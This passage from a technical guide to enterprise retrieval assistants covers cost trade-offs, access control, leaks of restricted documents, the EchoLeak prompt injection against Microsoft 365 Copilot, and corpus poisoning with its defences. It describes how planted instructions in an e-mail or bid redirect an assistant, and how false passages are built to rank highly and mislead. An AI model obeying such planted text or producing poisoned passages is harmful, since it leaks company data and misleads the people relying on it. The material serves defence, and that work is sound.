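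Pair also gives the example of a 100-page healthcare proposal in which the definition of "preventive care" affects funding discussed fifty pages later. A search for "preventive care" would find the definition but might miss the passage on funding. This agrees with LaRA's results on comparison and reasoning. Pair also claims that generic retrieval leads to more invented answers, but it offers no measurements. That claim is harder to reconcile with LaRA, where retrieval did better on questions without an answer. Both could be right, since a model that sees half of a rule may invent the other half even if it handles questions well when the topic is missing entirely.

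Full loading also makes errors easier to trace. If the model misses a clause that was in the window, staff know that the model overlooked it. With retrieval, they first have to find out whether the splitting, the index or the ranking was at fault. Pair itself uses retrieval for Pair Search, whose roughly 58,000 documents couldn't fit into any window.

### What each question costs

Providers usually charge by the token. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, put the cost of reading 100,000 tokens with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at $0.028, or $0.28 per million tokens. Scaled up in proportion, the purchasing assistant would pay

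600,000 × $0.28 / 1,000,000 = $0.168

per question with full loading, and

8,000 × $0.28 / 1,000,000 = $0.0022

with retrieval. The price belongs to a model version from July 2025, so a company should substitute its own provider's current rate. The ratio of 75 to 1 stays the same as long as the provider charges the same rate for long and short inputs. The figures leave out the cost of the answer, which is similar in both cases, and of building the index.

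Prompt caching narrows the gap. The provider stores the keys and values that the model computed for the beginning of an input and reuses them when the next input begins with exactly the same text. Lee and colleagues point out that if a company puts the question after the documents, the model processes the collection only once. Suppose the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for reused tokens.

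| Method | Cost of one question | Cost of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full loading, no cache | $0.168 | $16.80 |
| Full loading, reused tokens at a tenth of the price | $0.168 for the first, $0.017 after that | $1.83 |
| Retrieval of 8,000 tokens | $0.0022 | $0.22 |

Even then, full loading costs about eight times as much as retrieval. The two would cost the same only if the provider charged 1.3 per cent of the normal price for reused tokens (8,000 divided by 600,000). A cache also expires, and some providers may charge for filling or keeping it.

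Whether the difference matters depends on how many people are asking questions. A buyer who asks 20 questions a day would spend $3.36 on full loading without a cache, which is trivial next to the cost of missing a price clause. A company with 10,000 such employees would spend $33,600 a day.

The wait may bother the employee more than the price. Lee and colleagues report that, without a cache, Gemini 1.5 Pro took about 4 seconds on 32,000 tokens, 12 seconds on 128,000 and 100 seconds on a million. Interpolating gives about a minute for 600,000 tokens. Those times are from 2024 and newer systems may be faster, but the model still has to process the whole input before writing the first word. A cache removes most of that wait after the first question.

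Updating is simple with full loading, because the system reads the new file next time. If the system uses a cache, the order of the files matters, because each token's key and value depend on everything before it. A change forces the model to recompute the keys and values for all the text that follows. If the 78,000 tokens of e-mails and price lists come last, the other 522,000 tokens stay in the cache when a price list changes. If they come first, the model has to process everything again. A retrieval system only has to split and index the changed document, but it must also delete the old passages so that a superseded clause can't outrank its replacement.

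### Sending each question to the cheaper method

A system can also choose a method for each question. The 2024 study from Google DeepMind and Michigan found that both methods gave identical answers to 63 per cent of the questions, including identical wrong ones, so loading the full text often used more tokens without changing the answer. The study therefore proposed Self-Route, which tries retrieval first. The model receives the retrieved passages and an instruction to write "unanswerable" if they are insufficient. The system loads the full text only if the model gives that response. With Self-Route, GPT-4o matched its full-text score using 61 per cent of the tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro used 38 per cent and lost about three points.

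The weakness is that the model has to detect what is missing. If retrieval returns three of the five clauses, they look like enough to answer the question, and the model may never retrieve the rest. Full loading would have helped with exactly these questions.

Chen and colleagues' method, Pre-Route, has a model choose between loading the full text and retrieving from it before any search takes place. The model sees only the question, the document's type, title, length and opening lines, and some facts about the answering model and the search. It follows written guidelines, which include considering whether the evidence is likely to be scattered. With Qwen3-235B both choosing and answering on LaRA, Pre-Route loaded the full text for 29 per cent of questions and scored 3.47 on a scale of 0 to 4. Self-Route loaded it for 41 per cent and scored 3.39. Always loading the full text scored 3.46,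 and always retrieving scored 3.32.

The expected cost per question is

C = C_route + p·C_full + (1 − p)·C_retrieval

where p is the share of questions that receive the full text. If that 29 per cent carried over to the purchasing assistant, with a routing cost of $0.001, the average question would cost about 5 cents without a cache. Self-Route would cost about 7 cents and full loading 17. The saving is real, but the accuracy gains are small and don't appear everywhere. When Qwen-Max answered and DeepSeek-R1 chose the route, Pre-Route scored slightly lower than Self-Route (3.24 against 3.28). On multiple-choice questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark the researchers had not used to develop the method, its main benefit was that it loaded the full text less often.

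### Agents that search repeatedly

A third option is to let the model search repeatedly and decide after each search whether to run another. For example, if the first results include a clause that refers to an annex, the model can then search for the annex. This addresses the first cause of failure in the 2024 list, where the second search depends on the result of the first.

Repeated searching still costs less than full loading if the agent stops early. If the agent makes five searches that each add 8,000 tokens, and rereads everything so far each time, it reads 8,000 + 16,000 + 24,000 + 32,000 + 40,000 = 120,000 tokens, which costs 3.4 cents at the Qwen3 price. However, each search makes the employee wait longer.

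The evidence on accuracy is mixed and rather old. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-70B on LongBench v2, where full loading scored 30 per cent, one-pass retrieval 25 and interactive retrieval 33. On the benchmark's long documents, interactive retrieval scored 32 per cent and full loading 21, while on short ones full loading was ahead. None of these systems did well, since the questions have four options and guessing would score 25 per cent. Laitenberger and colleagues tested ReadAgent, which summarises a document page by page and then looks up the pages it needs. It used 86,000 tokens on average and still did worse than a single search that retrieved 20,000 tokens of passages and kept them in their original order. Today's models are much better at using search tools than those of 2024, so these results probably understate what an agent can do now.

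When an agent searches repeatedly rather than once, what it reads in one document affects what it looks for next, so a document can influence what else enters the context window. For example, a supplier who writes "see also the framework agreement of 2024" in a bid may lead the agent to retrieve that agreement.

### A procedure for choosing

The size of the collection, the type of question and the rate of change narrow the choice in most cases.

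1. Compare the size of the collection with the length at which the model works reliably, which may be well below the size of its window. If the collection is larger, use retrieval or an agent.
2. Look at the questions employees ask. For single facts, use retrieval with a generous budget and keep the passages in their original order. For comparisons and for reasoning across a document, load the documents concerned in full. If the question is about every document, such as which of the 40 contracts allow price rises, put it to the model once per document and combine the answers.
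3. Consider how often the material changes. Stable files are good candidates for a cache, while daily price lists belong at the end of the input or in a search index.
4. Test the remaining options on questions whose answers the staff know. Record whether the evidence reached the window as well as whether the answer was right, and include some questions that have no answer.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence for processing material in parts. They split documents that were too long for the context window, asked a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, about each part and chose the final answer by vote. The model's accuracy on the ∞Bench multiple-choice questions rose from 68 to 88 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from using text that the usual procedure would have cut from the middle of the document.

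For the employee's comparison, the procedure leads to a mix of loading and retrieval. The assistant loads the company rules and all three bids in full (122,000 tokens) and retrieves 8,000 tokens of clauses from the contracts. The total of 130,000 tokens is close to the lengths that researchers have tested, and it costs 3.6 cents per question at the Qwen3 price without a cache.

It also guarantees that the model reads the note signed with the procurement office's name, because it is in one of the bids. Searching the bids as well would not reliably keep the note out. Both the note and the employee's question mention the existing contracts, so the note could easily rank among the top 13 of 1,200 passages. Similarity depends on the wording, which the supplier chose. Outsiders have some influence even over Pre-Route, since it reads the title and opening lines that they wrote.

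The accuracy scores above would not reveal this problem, because they measure whether the system finds the right answer in documents that nobody has tampered with. Wang and colleagues observe that most retrieval methods assume their sources are reliable, and they cite tests in which models relied heavily on retrieved text whether or not it was correct. A pipeline could find every relevant clause and still load a stranger's instructions, or a contract reserved for the legal team, into the context window with the same status as the company's own rules.

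## Deciding which documents may enter the window

Each contract on a company's server has an access control list, which names the people or groups allowed to read it, and the server checks this list whenever someone opens the file. An assistant that reads the server through an account with access to everything bypasses this check, and may quote one of the legal team's 10 contracts to a buyer. To prevent this, the software has to repeat the check for the person asking before any text enters the window.

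### Copying access rights into the index

Large organisations usually grant rights to roles, such as buyer or lawyer, and assign people to roles. A user u may read every document that at least one of their roles may read:

acc(u) = ⋃ docs(r), over all roles r that u holds

The access control list belongs to the file, so it is lost when a retrieval pipeline cuts the file into passages. The indexing software therefore has to copy the file's access rights to each passage. In the purchasing example, the 40 contracts account for 800 of the 1,200 passages. If the contracts are equally long, the buyer may read 600 of these passages, and the other 200 belong to the legal team.

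Access rights should come from the file server. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protection methods for retrieval, warns that leaks soon return when a system has to infer permissions from text or work with imperfect metadata. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge which queries a role may make, and the model was right in 85 per cent of 389 synthetic cases. It made about 58 wrong decisions, which is far too many for a company that already has correct access lists.

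### Filtering before or after the search

The simplest design searches the whole index and then removes the passages that the user isn't allowed to read. If an assistant retrieves 13 contract passages for a buyer and a quarter of the collection is off limits, about 10 remain on average. But if the legal team's restricted contracts contain the most detailed clauses on a topic such as liability, nine of the 13 best matches could be removed, leaving four. The buyer could not tell from the answer that readable clauses ranked 14th or lower never reached the model.

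The system can compensate by fetching more candidates. To keep k passages on average, it needs about k/s candidates, where s is the share of the collection that the user may read. For the buyer, that means 13/0.75, or about 17. For an employee who may read only 3.6 per cent of a collection, 10 results require about 278 candidates. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, model what happens when a system fetches too few. With a small number of candidates c, the share of the correct results it finds is roughly

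c·s/k

so 40 candidates would give this employee only about 14 per cent of the right passages. The model ignores any link between the subject of a question and the user's rights, which is the problem in the liability example.

Filtering before the search avoids the shortage, because the system ranks only permitted passages. It can compare the question with every permitted passage when there are 1,200 in total, but this takes too long with millions. Databases of that size often use a graph that links each vector to similar ones, and the search follows these links. If it has to skip forbidden vectors, it may be unable to reach permitted ones. ACORN, a specialised graph index, improves the links to allow for such filters.

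### What separate indexes cost

A company can also build an index for each role, or for each combination of roles, so that a search covers only text the user is allowed to read. Searches are fast, but the company has to store a document several times if several groups may read it.

HoneyBee is a compromise between these designs. It starts with one index for everyone and repeatedly splits off the roles whose searches gain the most speed relative to the extra storage. Zhong and colleagues tested it on a million rows of Wikipedia text with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. The table compares each design with a single index whose results the database filters after the search. The speeds are for systems that find 95 per cent of the correct results.

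| Simulated permissions | Average share a user may read | Storage with an index per role | Storage with an index per combination of roles | HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 6 times as fast with 1.4 times the storage |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8 times | 74.9 times | 1.3 times as fast with 1.9 times the storage |
| Two-level roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8% | 7 times | 134 times | More than twice as fast with about 3 times the storage |
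| Two-level roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5% | 7 times | 408 times | Little to gain |

Splitting the index helps when each user may read only a small part of the collection and the roles form a clear hierarchy. In the last row, even a separate index for every role was hardly faster than filtering the results after the search. Real permissions are probably messier than the simulated hierarchy, so a company may not see the sixfold gain.

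The same trade-off appears on a small scale in the purchasing example. Suppose some lawyers also have purchasing rights and may read all 40 contracts. An index of 600 passages for buyers and one of 800 for these lawyers would take 75 per cent more storage than a single index. Alternatively, the company could store the 600 and the 200 separately and have the lawyers' searches cover both. HoneyBee's model assumes that search time grows with the logarithm of the index size, which gives

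(ln 600 + ln 200) / ln 800 ≈ 1.75

so their searches would take 75 per cent longer. Either cost is negligible for 800 passages. This company should filter before the search and leave separate indexes to organisations with millions of documents.

### When rights change

Permissions copied into an index can go out of date. If the legal team restricts a contract at ten in the morning and the index copies permissions every night, buyers can still retrieve the contract until that night's update.

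A second check closes most of this gap. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for AI agents that is designed to check permissions again at the moment of use. In a retrieval system, the index would search using its own copy of the rights, and the software would check the current rights to the 13 chosen passages on the file server just before loading them. That catches every withdrawal of rights but not new grants, because the index has already filtered those documents out. An employee may have to wait until the next update for a contract they have just been allowed to read, but that is safer than loading one they are no longer allowed to read.

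The design of the index also affects how easily users and roles can be added. In HoneyBee, adding a user requires only a new entry in a routing table. Adding a role may require another index, and after about five new roles, searches became slower than they would have been after a complete rebuild.

Contract text can also survive outside the index, in saved conversations and in the assistant's notes. When an agent resumes from a saved state, Zhang's system restores only the saved rights that are still valid. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a research group's assistant that records one scientist's preferred methods in a shared memory and later reveals that person's unpublished work to a colleague. The purchasing assistant could likewise reveal a discount it had read about in a restricted contract. A note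 should therefore be readable only by people who may read all the documents it draws on.

### Telling the model to withhold a document

The company could instead load all 40 contracts and tell the model not to reveal the 10 restricted ones to buyers. Everyone could then use the same window. Three studies from 2026 measured how often models break this kind of instruction.

*Doc-PP* (Jang, Chang and Lee, 2026) gave six models extracts from business and other reports with a rule against disclosing a particular item, such as a region's revenue, then asked for the item directly or requested a summary. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, 2026) stated the user's role and the disclosure policy in the prompt and counted an answer as a leak if it contained any forbidden fact, even reworded or rounded. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined tool calls,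 the structured requests by which a model operates other software. A memo in the input claimed that a customer's age, gender, income and occupation were required, although the policy prohibited passing them on.

| Test | Share of cases with a leak |
|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues, direct question | 8% (GPT-5.2) to 76% (Qwen3-VL Instruct) |
| Jang and colleagues, request for a summary | 26% (GPT-5.2) to 94% (Qwen3-VL Instruct) |
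| Srivastav and colleagues, company records | 18% (GPT-5.1), 29% (Mistral Large 3) |
| Srivastav and colleagues, clinical records | 27% (GPT-5.1), 27% (Mistral Large 3) |
| Dong and colleagues, strictest policy | 0 of 12 (two DeepSeek models), 8 of 18 (three Claude models) |

Jang and colleagues wrote the summary requests so that a complete answer had to include the forbidden value, which makes them a hard test, but the requests still resemble ordinary work. In one case, a model told not to disclose Middle East revenue calculated it from a percentage in a pie chart and the total in the text. The leak rate stayed between 60 and 70 per cent whether the model received two or 25 pages on each side of the evidence.

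The tool-call study used small samples, and its calls went to a local recorder, so no data left the system. Across all the policies the models could see, 40 of 90 sessions contained a leak. Such a leak matters for an assistant that sends e-mail, because an employee who sees only the final reply might never see what the assistant put into the call.

Newer models may leak less often. But even a modest rate adds up. If 20 questions a day touched on the restricted contracts and each had an independent 18 per cent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak that day would be

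1 − 0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.98

A model that refuses to state a secret may still reveal it in other outputs. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, yet the researchers could still detect its influence on other outputs. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story. The word never appeared, but a second model given two stories could match the word to the right one up to 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Models told to hide the word avoided its subject, which was also detectable. The effect disappeared in very short texts such as jokes. Few buyers will analyse an answer this way, but the experiments show that a loaded document can influence text that never mentions it.

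Excluding a restricted contract from the window prevents it from directly influencing the model's output, but its terms can still reach the buyer through another source. For example, a lawyer might have quoted the contract's price in an e-mail that the buyer is allowed to read.

### Documents that mix open and secret facts

Srivastav and colleagues argue against excluding passages from the window. A single paragraph may mention both public revenue growth and a confidential acquisition, so a filter has to withhold or reveal too much. A model also needs the exact revenue figure to tell a junior employee truthfully that the company was profitable. They therefore trained models to adjust the detail of an answer to the reader's role. Qwen-2.5-14B's leak rate on company records fell from 47 to 6 per cent, and its answers became slightly more accurate.

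That is a large improvement, and it may be the best available option for records that cannot be divided. But about one answer in 16 still leaked, and the study assumed that no attacker would tamper with the input. In the purchasing example, the restriction covers whole contracts, so the company gains little by taking that risk.

When a document mixes permitted and restricted facts, a company can prepare a version that contains only the permitted ones. A buyer could, for example, receive a restricted contract's delivery terms without its prices. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tests a similar choice with fictional characters who have perceived only part of an event. Removing the whole event from the input stopped leaks, but the character then reported the part it should have known in only 32 per cent of replies. When the input contained just what the character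 could perceive, the character reported that part in every reply. Asking the models to do the filtering themselves made them drop permitted facts as well. Someone therefore has to prepare the permitted version and keep it up to date.

Other researchers build permissions into the model. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which keeps a separate set of add-on weights for each access level and loads only the sets that the user is allowed to access. If a model learns the access rules instead, it has to apply them correctly each time. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules interacted.

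A model trained on confidential files can also leak them. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that a user should have access to a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to train it. Under that rule, only people entitled to read all 40 contracts could use a model trained on them. To let buyers use the model too, a company would have to leave the 10 restricted contracts out of the training data. Microsoft uses this approach in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own data.

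### Full loading for one user at a time

The software can enforce permissions without a search engine by listing the files that the user may read and loading all of them. The full set is 600,000 tokens, of which the 10 restricted contracts make up about 100,000. If the buyer may read all the e-mails but not those contracts, their window will contain about 500,000 tokens. A lawyer with purchasing rights would get all 600,000.

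The windows now differ, so prompt caching saves money only on the opening text that they share. The company should therefore put the shared material first: the rules, the 30 open contracts and the bids, or 422,000 tokens. The restricted contracts and personal e-mails follow. At the Qwen3 price, with reused tokens at a tenth of the normal rate, a buyer's question would cost

(422,000 × $0.028 + 78,000 × $0.28) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.034

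compared with $0.14 without a cache. If the contracts were in numerical order and the first was restricted, the buyer's and lawyer's inputs would differ after the 2,000 tokens of rules, and they could share almost nothing.

A cache also needs its own access rights. The software can't cut a restricted contract out of a lawyer's cached input and reuse the rest for a buyer, because the keys and values stored for the later text still depend on the contract. A user's request should reuse a cached input only if the user may read every document in it, the same condition that Bhatt and colleagues set for fine-tuned models. When someone loses access to a document, the software must stop matching their requests to caches that contain it. Stored answers need the same rules, or a buyer could receive an answer that the assistant wrote for a lawyer.

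Response times could also leak information, since a fast reply may mean that someone else has recently loaded the same text. Cached text is reused only when it matches exactly, so a user could only confirm a guess about a contract's wording. Separate caches for each permission group would prevent even that.

### When other people will read the answer

So far, the check has covered only the person asking. *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that blocking every unauthorised retrieval does not determine what happens when the user is authorised. The buyer may read all three bids, but if they ask the assistant to draft a reply to one bidder, the draft must not contain a rival's price.

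Bhatt and colleagues would check the rights of everyone who will receive the output. A document may enter the window only if it belongs to

⋂ acc(p), over all recipients p

A person's roles add to what they may read, but each additional recipient can only reduce what the model may use, because every recipient must be allowed to read every document in the window. For a reply to one supplier, the window could contain that supplier's bid, its contracts, and the public price lists. Applied strictly, this rule would also exclude the company's instructions to the assistant, which only employees may see, so the company would need a version it was willing to disclose.

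This is inconvenient but justified, because the supplier wrote some of the text the assistant reads and will also receive the reply. Bhatt and colleagues warn that hidden instructions in an incoming e-mail could make an assistant encode confidential data in its answer in a way that a person reviewing the draft wouldn't notice.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot could expose internal data to an outsider even when every read permission was correct. Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mails and the company files they are entitled to read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a work question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail together with internal files. The instructions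 then made it produce an answer that passed internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

The researchers reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it in June as CVE-2025-32711. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak is evidence that the method works but not that anyone used it to steal data.

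An access control list would have blocked nothing, because the employee was allowed to read the internal files and the e-mail was in their own mailbox. Such lists specify who may read a document, but not whether its author may influence an answer based on other documents. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, also notes that anyone may read files with a low security classification, even though an attacker might have written them. Besides instructions, [an outsider can plant false facts](#).

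Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping e-mails from outside the company separate from internal documents in the prompt. The software can leave out any outside text that a task doesn't need, but the comparison needs the bid that contains the note.

Permission checks keep the 10 restricted contracts out of the window that holds the note, as long as the assistant's search tool also runs with the buyer's rights and not an administrator's. The company can limit the damage further by having the assistant write its reply to the supplier in a new window that contains only what this supplier may see. But the comparison still puts the note beside 30 contracts the buyer may read, so the company must also limit what the assistant can send to keep it from attaching them.

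## Guarding a document collection against planted falsehoods

A bid can mislead the purchasing assistant without giving it any instructions. Suppose the company's contract with its current supplier caps price rises at 3 per cent a year, but a competing bidder writes in its bid that the cap is 12 per cent. If the employee asks how the bids compare with current terms and the assistant uses the bidder's figure, the current supplier will look worse than it is.

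Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a searchable collection so that the model gives a false answer. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, distinguish it from prompt injection, which changes the model's task rather than its answer. Planted falsehoods are written to be on topic, so a filter that discards irrelevant text is unlikely to remove them.

### The two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a successful attack. The search must return the planted text for the target question, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. They built each text from two parts, one for each condition:

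P = S ⊕ I

Here I is the false statement, S is the text that makes the search find it, and ⊕ joins the two. To produce I, they asked GPT-4 for about 30 words that would support the false answer, checked that a model given only those words gave that answer, and tried again if it didn't. For S they used the target question itself, since no text resembles the question more closely. In one example the question is who runs OpenAI, and the planted text says that Tim Cook has left Apple to take the job.

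They also tried each part alone on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia. The search always returned bare copies of the question, but these produced the false answer only 3 per cent of the time. The false statements alone succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, although the search missed about half of them. Together, the two parts succeeded in 97 per cent of cases. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the false statements alone always succeeded. The bidder's sentence about price caps may also work alone, because it already resembles a question about price caps.

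### From five planted texts to one

The attack in *PoisonedRAG* became the standard test for later work. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question for 100 questions in each collection, without access to the search model.

| Collection | Honest texts | Attack success, PaLM 2 | Attack success, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
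| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

The attacker planted only five texts among millions, but the system retrieved just five passages per question, so 96 per cent of what the model read on Natural Questions came from the attacker. When the system retrieved more passages than the attacker had planted, the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the method works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. The attack also succeeded less often against an agent that searched repeatedly, at rates of 72, 58 and 52 per cent on the three question sets.

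Later attacks try to succeed with a single document. CorruptRAG, proposed in *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, plants a document stating that the latest data confirm the false answer, which gives the model a reason to disregard older texts. A claim to be the latest version would be plausible in a purchasing department, where letters regularly amend contracts. AuthChain relies on chains of evidence and authoritative language, according to *Architecture Matters* (2026).

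There is less evidence about current models. *Architecture Matters* cites a 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks in which planted texts also worked on more advanced retrieval systems, though systems built on Claude resisted much better than others. The 97 per cent figure from 2024 is therefore a poor estimate for a model released this year. Test collections have changed less than models. *ToxicRAG* (2026) tests a single-document attack on public academic benchmarks and local indexes, but not on a live system. Wikipedia often states a fact on several pages, while a company's archive may state a price cap in only one clause of one contract.

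### Restricting who can write to the collection

These experiments all start with the attacker's text already in the collection. Zou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put it there by editing Wikipedia, publishing a website, or having an insider add a file to a company's private database. They cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents.

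A company has more control over its own archive. It can let only the legal team add contracts, require a second person to approve each change, and log who added what. These controls take staff time but hardly any computing. Their success rate can't be compared with those of the filters, because the experiments assume the controls have already failed. A dishonest insider with write access could also still plant a falsehood.

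The company has to accept bids from suppliers, but it can keep them in a separate index. A question about the present supplier's price cap would then search only signed contracts, and the false 12 per cent could not appear in the results. A comparison, however, needs both the contracts and the bids. In the arrangement chosen earlier for that task, the assistant loads all three bids in full, so the false figure enters the context window without a search.

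### Comparing passages with one another

An attacker who writes several passages to target one question tends to produce near-copies. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, measured an average similarity of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among genuine ones on MS MARCO. Their defense, RAGDefender, uses this difference to filter the search results before the model reads them.

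The defense first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted. For questions that one passage can answer, it groups the passages into two clusters and picks five characteristic words. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it treats the larger cluster as planted; otherwise, it treats the smaller one as planted. The size of that cluster is the estimate, N. For questions that need several passages, it counts the passages that are unusually similar to the rest.

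The filter then finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs, or the single most similar pair if N is 1. A passage's score is the sum of the squared similarities of those pairs that include it, and the filter removes the N passages with the highest scores. If N is 3, for example, it uses the three most similar pairs and removes three passages.

With 20 planted and five genuine passages per question, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 3 per cent of cases and the correct one in 73 per cent. The filter needed no extra calls to a language model and took about 0.8 seconds per question. Attackers who knew the method succeeded in 8 to 13 per cent of cases when they replaced words with synonyms, paraphrased or did both.

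The filter worked less well in a system called BlendedRAG, where it only reduced the average success rate from 90 to 62 per cent. Kim and colleagues also warn that performance is inconsistent when more than 10 passages are retrieved, and the purchasing assistant retrieves 13.

*TrustRAG* (2025) describes a related defence. It splits the retrieved passages into two clusters with the k-means algorithm, removes suspiciously dense groups, and has the model combine what remains with its own knowledge. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found TrustRAG generally effective, but in many settings it was less accurate than an undefended system under no attack, usually by more than 20 per cent. Its filtering stage often removed every retrieved text, even when all were harmless. The model must then answer from its built-in knowledge, which may cover the capital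 of France but not a company's contract prices.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured how many honest documents such filters discard. They ran the filters on an ordinary processor over four collections with planted texts. The third filter in the table looks for contradictions between passages and keeps a consistent set. The middle column applies each removal rate to the five clauses the employee's comparison needs, assuming the errors are independent.

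| Filter | Honest documents removed | Chance that all five clauses survive | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 5.7% | 75% | 0.02 seconds |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 24.4% | 25% | 0.13 seconds |
| Contradiction check | 42.0% | 7% | 7.3 seconds |

Contracts may be an especially bad case for clustering defences. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes another such defence, acknowledges that honest documents in close agreement can look coordinated, and that a few planted texts may form a pattern too weak to detect. Contracts that share a template have almost identical price clauses, so a filter that removes the most similar passages could discard those clauses and keep the bidder's single false sentence.

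### Why the tests may flatter the filters

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and argue that many planted texts were easy to detect because of how researchers made them. Eight evaluations verifiably used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, as in *PoisonedRAG*. Five others used texts with a different giveaway, such as repeated fragments or an unusual length. Twelve of the 21 did not report how often the defence, as deployed, removed honest documents.

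Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from the original *PoisonedRAG* texts and changed nothing else. The search still found 93 per cent of them. RAGuard, a filter the pair had rebuilt for the test, missed 76.3 per cent, up from 19.1 per cent before the deletion. In a medical collection, they padded planted texts to normal length with shuffled words, and the share that TrustRAG's first stage missed rose from zero to 82.7 per cent. They don't claim that their own filter is better, and an attacker who knew how it worked got 97.7 per cent of planted documents past it.

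The supplier's bid would have neither giveaway, because it is as long as any other bid and its author has no reason to copy the employee's question into it. A company testing a filter should therefore write its falsehoods in the style of real bids and count the genuine clauses the filter removes.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which asks the model the same question once for each passage, in separate context windows, and then combines the answers. This doesn't identify the planted passage, but the passage can corrupt only the answer produced from it.

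Free-text answers are hard to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. The model then writes the final answer from the frequent keywords, without seeing the passages. A second version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each next token. No run can add more than 1 to any token's total, whatever its passage says.

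Xiang and colleagues tested both on small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, with 10 passages of which the attacker controlled one. Attacks that had succeeded in up to 97 per cent of short-answer cases now succeeded in at most 15 per cent. They also calculated the share of questions that the models would answer correctly whatever the attacker wrote in that passage, which was 69 to 71 per cent for multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent for short-answer questions. Without an attack, accuracy on short answers fell by at most seven percentage points, and sometimes rose.

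Kim and colleagues report far worse results for RobustRAG, including an 84 per cent attack success rate in the test where RAGDefender's was 3 per cent. But that test had 20 planted passages and only one with the correct answer. Xiang and colleagues say that RobustRAG needs useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones, so it offers no protection under the conditions of this test.

Separate runs took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as one combined run. The model still reads each passage once, but it rereads the instructions in every run. If the purchasing assistant reads 10 passages of 600 tokens with the 2,000 tokens of company rules, one combined run uses 8,000 tokens and ten separate runs use 26,000. At the Qwen3 price, the cost rises from 0.22 to 0.73 cents, not counting the final step or any caching.

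The method suits questions that a single passage can answer. For other questions, Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting them into simpler ones, which here would mean asking about each supplier's price cap before comparing the caps.

### The bound for a vote over ten passages

A simplified version with multiple-choice answers shows where the guarantee comes from. The software asks the question ten times, with one passage each time, and takes the most frequent answer. Suppose seven passages support the right answer, two support the same wrong one, and one leads the model to abstain. The attacker now rewrites c of the seven good passages so that they support the wrong answer. The vote becomes

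7 − c against 2 + c

Corrupting two passages leaves 5 votes to 4, and the right answer still wins. Corrupting three gives 4 to 5 and reverses the result. In general, an answer with r votes is safe from c such changes if its strongest rival has w votes and

r − w > 2c

When an attacker adds passages instead of rewriting them, the additions push the lowest-ranked passages out of the ten. Xiang and colleagues count the votes of the original passages that would remain, and the leading answer is safe if its lead is larger than the number of additions. In the worst case here, the displaced passages all support the right answer. The lead is then 5 − 2 = 3 after two additions, which is enough, but 4 − 2 = 2 after three, which is too small, so the limit is two, as before. If at least one of the three displaced passages supports the wrong answer, the remaining lead is at least 5 − 1 = 4, and the right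 answer still wins after three additions.

This guarantee holds for any wording the attacker chooses, even if the attacker knows exactly how the method works. It ensures only that the leading answer stays in the lead, so if the seven honest passages share a mistake, the vote will return that mistake.

### Why one shared window has no such bound

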